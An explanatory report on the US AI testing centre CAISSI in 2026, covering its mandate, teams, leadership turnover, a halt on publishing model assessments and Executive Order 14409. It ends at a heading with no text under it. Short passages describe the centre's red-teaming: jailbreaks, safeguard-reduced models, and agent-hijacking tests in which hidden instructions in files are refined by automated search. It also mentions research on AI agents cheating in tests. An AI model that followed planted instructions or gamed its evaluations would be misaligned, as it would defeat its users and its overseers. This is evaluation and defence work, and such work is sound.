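# CAISSI without a permanent director: the US AI testing center in late 2026

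## What CAISSI is and what its director does

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models for national-security risks. It has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned on July 20, 2026. The acting director is Arvind Raman, who also heads the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center is also under instruction to stop publishing its assessments of individual models. That instruction became known on June 9, 2026, but NIST has since posted items on two Chinese models.

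The halt became known about six weeks before Fall left, so the vacancy cannot have caused it, and other changes at the center may also have separate causes. To identify which changes the vacancy did cause, readers need to know what the center could do when it had a director. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that by the time Fall resigned, the White House was treating the center's work as a key way to find out which new models marked a step change in capability. The center's legal powers and budget never grew to match that role.

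### Three names

NIST set up CAISSI in 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was meant partly to support the duties that Biden's executive order on AI had given the Commerce Department, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. It suited NIST, which develops voluntary standards and measurement methods and does not regulate. The institute worked on AI safety broadly, defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. It also agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Dastin reported for Reuters, and it worked with similar bodies abroad.

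Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but Meyer thought the cuts then under discussion would end it. The institute narrowly escaped those cuts, and by May officials were planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited a draft press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities.

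On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced another new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that AI systems would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under the new name.

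Carson was right about testing, since the new center kept the voluntary agreements with developers and still evaluated models for dangerous capabilities. But its purposes changed. Commerce told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the center plainly geopolitical work, such as comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models and opposing foreign regulation of American technology. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with safety evaluation continuing.

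Seven weeks later, on July 23, 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan added seventeen tasks to the center's workload, including national-security evaluations, security research and the study of global competition in AI. But the next day Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), argued that NIST, the center's parent agency, should return to basics and work on standards instead of safety evaluation, as reported in FedScoop's *Kratsios: NIST needs ‘to go back to basics’*.

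The center got its third name after Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29, 2026. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order uses the term for whatever US law already defines as AI, including fairly simple software that makes predictions or recommendations. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants already in force keep the old wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Kratsios had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's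 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that adoption has been uneven, with some agencies still saying "AI" in early December.

By September 30, NIST had already put the center's new name on its website and retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. The center's mandate did not change. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks, in the same order, as the list Commerce issued in June 2025. Apart from the switch from "AI" to "SI", the only substantive difference is that Commerce named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner on standards, while NIST now writes "NIST staff". NIST may well have made that edit before the order.

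### Tasks and teams

The first of the six tasks is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The center also makes agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It assesses American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It examines adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, covert behavior and foreign influence. It coordinates evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, OSTP and the intelligence agencies. Finally, it represents American interests abroad by opposing regulation that Washington considers burdensome and by taking part in setting international standards.

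NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the center as a "startup within government" with offices in Washington and San Francisco. It has six teams, none of which was hiring when NIST updated the page on September 30, 2026.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to find weaknesses, and drafts advice on building and running them securely |
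| Applied Systems | Studies AI in real workplaces, including its effect on productivity, and checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure |
| Chem/Bio | Tests what models can do in chemistry and biology, such as designing biological molecules, and what that means for national security |
| Cyber | Tests how well models find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and automate attacks |
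| Frontier Assessment | Assesses the general capabilities of American and foreign models, works with developers on tests before release and briefs officials |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with developers and universities, writes guidelines and coordinates standards work with the rest of NIST |

Only part of this work requires access to unreleased models. The Applied Systems team can study a product after its release, and the Partnerships team can write guidelines without testing anything. The number of documents the center publishes is therefore a poor measure of how much pre-release testing it does.

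### How a model gets tested

Pre-deployment testing, which the center does before a developer releases a model to the public, starts with a memorandum of understanding. A developer that signs one gives the center privileged access to its models before and after release. The developer also waives its terms of service so the center's staff may jailbreak the model (get it past its own safeguards) and probe it for security flaws. NIST (2026) set out these terms for its advisory committee in its *NIST Artificial Intelligence Update* of March 27.

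Once the staff have access, they can run several kinds of evaluation. Automated tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. National-security tests cover dual-use cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, meaning those that could help an attacker as well as a legitimate user. The center draws on other agencies for these tests through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members in March included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

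Tests of agents need a more elaborate set-up. They measure the risk of hijacking, in which an agent working for its user reads an email or file containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows those instead. For these tests, the center built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also automated the attacker's side with an evolutionary search that tries out attacks on a model and improves them. The center measures the model's security by how much of this optimization it takes to break it. NIST said it took this approach because standard security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will hold up against an attacker who adapts.

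The center then shares the results confidentially with the developer, who can use them to strengthen the model's safeguards, and passes findings to national-security agencies for their own work. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. Testing does not require a public report, so it can continue if the center stops publishing, but outsiders then lose their best way to tell whether it is continuing.

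The center also has research agreements with outside groups such as the AI evaluator METR, the think tank RAND and Carnegie Mellon University, which give it private benchmarks and data rather than unreleased models. It needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, one whose developer has put the trained parameters online for anyone to download. The center can test such a model after its release, and the developer has no say in the testing. NIST's list of the center's publications includes evaluations of several open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

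### What the center cannot do

The center cannot license a model, block its release or force a developer to hand it over. Trump's June 2, 2026 order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, did not change this. It expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models but did not require licensing or clearance before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The restraint is deliberate. In May 2025, Lutnick described the center as a place to go to ask whether someone had checked a model, and added "we're not going to regulate it", as reported in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

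Garance Burke of the Associated Press contrasts the AI center with the car safety regulator in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), carried by ABC News. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The AI center can test models if developers give it access, but publication is on hold and its standards are voluntary. Its influence depends on the quality of its findings and on the willingness of developers and officials to act on them. This makes it unusually dependent on trust and on people with enough standing to get a response.

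The center is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. Britain therefore spends roughly $80 million, despite having a far smaller AI industry. Carson warned in 2025 that lawmakers next needed to give the center enough resources and authority. By August 2026 OpenAI, whose models the center tests, was also asking policymakers to give the center more money and support. The budget was already small before Fall resigned, so any director would have faced this problem.

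### The director's post

NIST describes the center as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. This is more exact than the Associated Press's description of it as an independent division of the Commerce Department, since Commerce said in June 2025 that the center would continue to operate within NIST. The center's director therefore normally reports to the NIST director, who reports to the commerce secretary. Raman holds both director jobs, so as the center's director he reports to himself.

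The commerce secretary picks the director. Gina Raimondo, Biden's secretary, named the first one on February 7, 2024, and when Fall resigned, the Commerce Department expected to announce a successor while Raman reviewed candidates, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Nothing in this history suggests that the Senate has a role. The NIST director, by contrast, needs Senate confirmation, and an acting NIST director can serve only 210 days from the start of a vacancy, as Axios (2025) explained when that job was open. Federal law sets such a limit only for posts that need confirmation. An acting director of the center has no comparable deadline, so the department can fill the position in a day or leave it unfilled for as long as it likes.

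The director's powers can only be inferred from a fairly general job description. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), the first director was to provide executive leadership, management and oversight of the institute, and to coordinate with NIST, the Commerce Department and other agencies on policy and technical work. A chief technology officer was responsible for the main technical programs. The director therefore sets priorities inside the unit and represents it elsewhere in government, but superiors can overrule the director on both. A permanent appointment does not prevent this, as the publication halt came while Fall held the job.

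The first director was Elizabeth Kelly, previously an economic policy adviser in Biden's White House. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, became chief technology officer, and in April 2024 Raimondo added other senior staff, including the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Kelly left after a year, in the first week of February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

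After that, the post seems to have been vacant for about fourteen months. When NIST (2025) presented its leadership changes to its advisory committee that June, it listed acting heads for several offices and announced the center's new name, but named no director for the center. At the committee's March 2026 meeting, the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the center.

During those months, the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and draft guidelines for automated evaluations. It also signed an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. The center could therefore test, publish and make agreements without a permanent director, although it faced a less demanding White House and weaker models than in late 2026. That first vacancy ended in April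 2026, when two directors arrived in the same month.

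## Collin Burns: removed after four days in April 2026

Collin Burns is a machine-learning researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the center tests. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to lead the center, then called CAISI. The administration pushed him out four days after he started, and Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term, took his place.

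### What Burns had worked on

A model's answers are not always a good guide to the information it contains, which makes AI models harder to test. Burns made his name with research on this problem. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he led *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a paper on finding that information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. He and his co-authors gave models each question twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no", and trained a small classifier on the activations without giving it the correct answers. They trained it to assign the two versions probabilities that added up to one, since exactly one must be true, and to avoid giving each a half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method picked the right answer about four percentage points more often than asking the models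 directly.

At OpenAI, Burns led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Using a weak model in place of the human, the team trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. When the team also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The gains were much smaller in predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

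Burns had also helped write MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was a standard measure of a model's general ability for several years. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, his LinkedIn profile showed him on Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024. That gave him recent experience with the kind of model the center most needed to understand, but Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration.

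### The dates

The best-documented date is Thursday, April 23, when Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported for the conservative news site the Daily Signal that Commerce had chosen Burns and then, while he was still being onboarded, had chosen Fall instead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Burns held the job for four days. If he was out by April 23, he must have started by Monday, April 20, counting both his first and last days. He could have started earlier, because Mitchell does not say how long Commerce took to switch to Fall.

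The Washington Post also reported that Burns had to resign. MeriTalk dates Fall's selection to a week after the Post's report, which is hard to reconcile with the Daily Signal's account unless the Post published around April 16. A simpler explanation is that MeriTalk was counting to the day NIST confirmed Fall's role by email, some days after Commerce picked him. Nimitz Tech's Washington policy newsletter, *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), favors this explanation because it treated the removal as news of the week on April 27.

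Accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job. Mitchell's headline describes a change of plan, and a Commerce official thanked Burns for his "willingness to serve", wording that makes it sound as if his selection fell through. Other accounts describe the removal of a sitting director, and Axios describes four days on the job. Both versions can be true, because new federal employees usually spend their first days on paperwork and briefings.

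### The reasons given

Commerce gave no reason for removing Burns. The unnamed official who thanked him told the Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A department spokesman, also unnamed, then said Fall had the "scientific leadership" the job required, but did not say whether Burns lacked it.

According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Nimitz Tech mentions concerns about his ties to the company and a lack of internal vetting. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, reports that the White House stepped in and attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. None of the three accounts names an official as the source for its explanation.

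These reports can't be counted as separate confirmations, because they may all go back to the same reporting by the Post. MeriTalk cites the Post, Axios hedges with "reportedly", Nimitz Tech summarizes other outlets' news, and Transformer doesn't give a source for its version. Mitchell's own sources, "familiar with the matter", confirmed the change of director but not the motive for it.

Even so, the Post's explanation is probably right in outline. If Commerce hired Burns without clearing him with the White House, as the vetting complaint implies, officials there could easily have learned of his background only after he started, even though he listed the job in question on LinkedIn. On this reading, the White House objected because of the quarrel with Anthropic, and did so late because Commerce hadn't checked with it first.

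### The quarrel with Anthropic

The dispute began early in 2026, when talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. At one point the White House considered an executive order against the company.

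Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. By mid-June a federal judge had concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But later that month, the Washington Examiner published Chakraborty's *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (2026) with an undated video, under a headline about Anthropic losing a bid to block the designation. Both can be true, since a company can lose one request for relief and win another. The dispute mattered for Burns because it was still unresolved in April.

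The government was still working with Anthropic, however. Mitchell notes an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model released to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities. The center's 2024 testing agreement with Anthropic also continued. When Commerce announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI shortly after Fall's arrival, a spokesperson told Axios that the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force, under updated terms.

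The administration was willing to use and test Anthropic's models, so the objection to Burns must have been narrower. It must have concerned either the conflict of interest in having a former employee judge the company's models for the government, or the politics of giving a prominent job to someone from a company that had defied the Pentagon. The reporting does not show which mattered more, and officials may not have separated the two.

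### Fired, or asked to resign?

The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the director was fired. The Post reported that he was asked to resign. Mitchell's article ends with a correction saying that an earlier version described Burns as leaving the center, which could mean that he stayed on in another role.

The Daily Signal's correction withdrew the statement that Burns would leave but did not say that he would stay. The outlet may have been unable to confirm what would happen to him after he lost the director's job. None of these accounts gives him another title at the center. In July, MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* called Fall the second director to resign within three months, which counts Burns as the first. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), published when Fall resigned, revisited the April episode without mentioning another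 role for Burns.

Most likely, Burns resigned because the administration told him to, and he did not stay at the center. "Fired" is a fair description, though "asked to resign" is more exact. It is unknown whether he briefly remained on the payroll, but that does not affect who led the center.

### Who controls the post

Commerce chose Burns. If the Post and Transformer are right, the White House then overruled the department within a week. It didn't need special power over the position, because the president can fire the commerce secretary. Commerce announced the outcome as its own decision, which it formally was.

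This gives the White House an effective veto over the director, although one case does not show how often it intends to use it. The April reversal may have been a one-off caused by a forgotten check. But in the autumn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House officials to co-manage the center, which suggests a more lasting interest.

Burns's removal did not create the present vacancy, because Commerce had Fall lined up almost immediately, but it may have made the job harder to fill after Fall left. Most people who have tested the most advanced models from the inside work for a handful of companies, and in April a recent job at one of them disqualified Burns. A candidate from industry must now also consider the risk of giving up a well-paid position and losing the new one within days. Nimitz Tech saw the episode as part of a wider difficulty in bringing technical talent into government.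 There is no public evidence that anyone has turned the job down for this reason, so the removal is only a plausible contributing cause of the vacancy.

### Was the reversal justified?

No official has defended the removal in detail, but there is a reasonable case for it. The center's director oversees tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and its direct competitors, and those competitors could fairly worry about a director who had just left Anthropic. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency gives permission. This restriction would have been awkward for Burns because Anthropic was one of the center's main partners and had just produced the model that most worried the government. In June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Transformer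 reports that Fall then held technical meetings with the company. Burns would have needed special permission to attend those meetings.

Another argument for the removal is that the center cannot compel anyone, so a director whom the White House distrusted would have had trouble getting officials to act on the center's findings. Replacing such a director after four days was arguably better than keeping him and ignoring him.

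Critics can answer that the administration could have managed the conflict of interest without removing Burns, by having a deputy handle Anthropic's models or asking the ethics office for a waiver. The center already employed people from the companies it tests, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objections concern only Anthropic. If the worry had been industry ties in general, his time at OpenAI should have counted against him too, although it was less recent.

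The removal was also poorly timed, because Burns had inside knowledge of Anthropic and the administration was trying to understand an Anthropic model, Mythos. According to Nimitz Tech, early tests of Mythos had found hundreds of software flaws that nobody had detected before, and the administration was coordinating several agencies to assess the danger. Transformer, which calls Burns "highly respected", lists his removal first among several steps by which the administration sidelined the center in the spring and early summer.

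The conflict of interest was real and would have justified strict limits on what Burns could handle, but it was a weaker reason to remove him. The administration could also have raised it before he started, when dropping him would have done both sides much less harm. There is even less support for the argument that a different director would have more influence with the administration. Fall had served under Trump and did not have Burns's connection to Anthropic, yet Transformer found that the center was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June.

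## Chris Fall: three months as director, April to July 2026

The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a manager of government science, in place of a machine-learning researcher. He had run research programs in or close to the federal government since at least 2012, and press accounts of his career mention no AI research of his own.

Fall was acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research from 2017 to 2018 and worked at the Energy Department from 2018 to 2021, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). At the department, he was acting head of the agency that funds early-stage energy technology, then led the Office of Science, the country's largest supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. The Senate confirmed him for that post, according to MITRE's *Chris Fall*. He had also handled defense programs at OSTP. In December 2021 he joined MITRE,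 a nonprofit that does research for federal agencies, as Martin reported in *Chris Fall Joins Mitre Labs as Vice President of Applied Sciences* (2021). He oversaw about 1,100 people there, in fields such as quantum computing, synthetic biology and space.

When Commerce picked Fall for the center, MeriTalk reported that his most recent employer was MITRE. Bennet adds a later job, as senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Fall had probably left MITRE by late 2025, so he may well have been working at the department for some months when it needed to replace Burns. That would help explain how Commerce found a new director within days. He had also served in Trump's first term, so the White House was unlikely to object to him.

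A department spokesperson told MeriTalk that Fall would help America "lead the world in evaluating frontier AI models" and advance technical standards that protect national and economic security, but did not cite anything specific he had done. His record suited part of the job, because the center relies on the Energy Department and the military for much of its national-security testing and he had worked for both. He did not have Burns's inside knowledge of how companies build the most advanced models.

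### The May 5 agreements

On May 5, less than two weeks after news of Fall's selection, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements were the main public act of his term, although negotiations must have started before he arrived. Under them, the center would evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do joint research on AI security.

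According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and evaluators can measure that ability more directly without the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

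Reuters reported that under the deal, the companies would hand over new models before deploying them. NIST said more loosely that the agreements "enable" evaluation before release, and it did not specify which models were covered, a minimum testing period or a penalty for releasing a model untested. The agreements were voluntary, like the earlier ones.

The earlier agreements were those OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* points out. The center now had agreements with five developers instead of two. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but NIST did not say which terms had changed. NIST said Lutnick had made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI, a claim other officials soon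 contested.

NIST also said that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure shows that the center did a good deal of testing it never wrote up in public. It is hard to interpret further because NIST did not separate tests done before release from those done afterwards, or say how many different models the evaluations covered. Nearly all of the work must have been done before Fall arrived, since he had been in the job for about two weeks.

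Of the three companies, Microsoft gave the fullest account of its side. It said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behavior, routes to misuse and ways a system can fail. The two would develop shared datasets and procedures so that others could reproduce the tests. The agreement was therefore partly a research project, which a company could continue even when it had no new model to submit. Microsoft signed a separate agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute at the same time, covering high-risk capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

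### The announcement disappears

The center's announcement stayed on the web for about three days. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, dates its removal to Friday, May 8. Rozen (2026) reports in a Reuters article, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link produced an error message by the following Monday and later led to the center's general website. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately answered Rozen's questions. The deletion did not keep the terms secret, because the text was still in the email bulletin that NIST had sent to subscribers.

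The only explanation for Fall's removal comes from the Washington Post, which, according to Uren, attributed it to "sensitivity" from the White House. The Post's reporting relies on anonymous sources. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating AI models. One source called the dispute a "knife fight". According to Uren, the National Cyber Director had proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence that would have duplicated much of the work of Fall's center.

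The Post's word "sensitivity" does not specify what the White House disliked. The announcement called the center industry's main point of contact before the administration had settled who would hold that role, which alone could have annoyed the other side. The timing may also have been a problem. Politico reported on the day of the announcement that the administration was considering a government vetting process for new models. By Thursday the administration was backing away from tighter regulation, so a page about government tests before release would have looked awkward on Friday. Both explanations could be true, but the dispute over roles seems better supported because the Post's sources described it directly.

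Uren thought the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not control it. He argued that Commerce's center had a head start in staff and infrastructure, and that the National Security Agency is not the natural place for expertise on chemical and biological weapons. His case for keeping the center is sensible, but it did not settle who could speak publicly about the tests.

### Did the agreements survive?

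The center's testing arrangements with Microsoft, Google, and xAI probably continued after the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing them. No company or agency announced a withdrawal, and Microsoft still listed its May 5 post on its policy blog in September. In May, The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* argued that the deletion did not mean the program had been canceled, and took the redirect to the center's website as a sign that the relationship was intact. When Fall resigned in July, Quartz described the center as working with all five developers to test unreleased models.

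The redirect is weak evidence, since web staff often send dead links to a home page. Quartz may also have been repeating the original announcement without rechecking each agreement. The better argument is that no party had an obvious reason to end a voluntary arrangement quietly, and that the reported objection was about publicity and control within the government. Still, no named official seems to have said after May 8 that the three new agreements remained in force.

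The center was still doing work under its older agreement with Anthropic. Commerce lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after about two weeks. According to The Daily Signal, Anthropic said at the time that the center's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was describing a test of its own product, and outsiders had no report from the center to compare with its account because the publication halt was in force by then.

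That halt was the second time in about a month that the center had lost control of what it could tell the public, and Fall was director both times. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, addressed his letter about the halt, *CAISI Letter* (2026), to the National Cyber Director and the head of OSTP, not to Fall or Lutnick.

### The resignation

Fall resigned on Monday, July 20. Commerce spokesperson Benno Kass confirmed it to Axios, and another spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that Raman would become acting director. Neither gave a reason. The department gave Johnson no further details, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters, according to Quartz.

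An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary, but the department had not said so in public. In April its spokesperson presented Fall as the leader the center needed to make America first in the world at evaluating AI, which is an odd way to introduce a temporary director. In the May 5 announcement NIST called him "CAISI Director", without "acting" or "interim", whereas the department called Raman "Acting CAISI Director" on the day Fall left. The official also had a motive for the remark, since a planned exit looks better than losing a second director in three months.

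But the remark may still be true. Commerce chose Fall in a hurry, apparently from its own staff, and a department in a hurry might well ask a senior adviser to fill in while it looked for someone else. NIST had no confirmed director in April, so it would have been reasonable to let the new one choose the center's permanent head. Raman took office on June 30, and the same official said that by July 20 he had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so he must have started almost at once, or even before his swearing-in.

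But an early search does not prove that Commerce had planned in April for Fall to serve only briefly. Fall could have told his superiors in June that he wanted to leave, or they could have told him that they wanted someone else, and Raman would have started looking at about the same time. Later reports add no independent support. Bennet wrote that officials had understood the job as interim from the outset, and Quartz wrote that Fall was never meant to stay long, but both were repeating what the official had told Axios.

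Most likely, some people at Commerce saw Fall as a stopgap and the department chose not to say so. That would explain why he did not stay for years, but not why he left on July 20, before anyone was ready to take over. A temporary director could easily have stayed until his successor arrived.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 that public reporting indicated the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, and asked for the justification (Khanna, 2026). There is good evidence that the White House ousted Burns. But the reports published when Fall left describe a resignation and do not mention pressure from the White House, and Khanna wrote earlier in the same letter that Fall had resigned. No one has reported that Fall quit because of the deleted page or the publication halt,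 though both would have given a director reasons to quit.

He also left as the government was taking on more of the work he had been hired to lead. Quartz, citing CNBC, described a program called Gold Eagle that would let the government decide which partners could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That would go well beyond voluntary testing and make the quality of the government's technical advice more important.

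### A successor "in the coming weeks"

On the day Fall left, Axios reported that Commerce expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". The estimate was believable, since the department had replaced Burns within days and Raman was already looking at candidates. The post was still vacant more than three weeks later, when Khanna wrote to Lutnick that the delay was dangerous because Chinese models were improving so quickly. By early December the vacancy had lasted more than four months, longer than Fall's term.

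Fall does not seem to have explained his departure in public. His best-known statement as director is from the May 5 announcement, in which he called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI". On October 13, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026), a Washington think tank, announced that he had joined as vice president in its Economic Security and Technology Department, which includes its AI center. The announcement came twelve weeks after he resigned, so it is weak evidence that he left Commerce to take the job.

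## The June 2026 order to stop publishing model assessments

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. Chris Fall was still the director and did not resign until July 20, so the vacancy cannot have caused the halt. Officials tied the instruction to an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed a week before the report. That order gave other agencies the lead in testing the most capable models but did not mention the center or its reports.

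### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing it once. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a new model, and the Brennan Center says Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The final version allows up to 30 days. The Brennan Center also says the release of Anthropic's Mythos was part of the motive for issuing an order.

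Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) matters most for the center. It gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary review of new models. CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

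The testing process relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. These benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so they leave out the chemical and biological risks that the center also studies. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves the NSA director to set that threshold after consulting several other officials.

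The review has three parts, all optional for the developer. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who may get the model well before the public does. The order rules out reading any of this as a mandatory license or clearance. The Brennan Center notes that it is unclear what happens if the testers are still working, or still disagree with the developer, when the 30 days run out. The company could apparently release the model anyway.

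The order divides the work as follows. The clearinghouse in the second column is a separate project for finding and fixing software flaws.

| Body | Clearinghouse | Designing the tests and the review | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | Shares the lead | No stated role |
| NSA | Advises | Shares the lead | Decides |
| CISA | Advises | Shares the lead | Advises |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises | Advises |
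| President's science adviser | No stated role | Advises | Advises |
| Commerce, through the NIST director | No stated role | Advises | No stated role |

Commerce has the smallest role of any body in the table. The center could contribute only through NIST or under a general clause about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". NIST had no confirmed director until almost halfway through the 60 days, and its new director, Arvind Raman, was also running the center for the last twelve days before the deadline.

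The order left in place the center's agreements with developers, its work on chemical and biological risks, its standards work and its evaluations of foreign models. The center's role in cybersecurity, the field that worried the administration most, shrank. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not make clear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks, so the center's staff could still do some of it. Transformer reported that the center was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards.

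The choice of lead agencies was odd if the aim was to use existing expertise. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and the agency had lacked a Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office. Treasury knows a good deal about threats to banks but much less about AI. The NSA is strong in cybersecurity, although it too had lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. CAISSI was small, but it had been testing these companies' models since the Biden administration.

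### Gold Eagle

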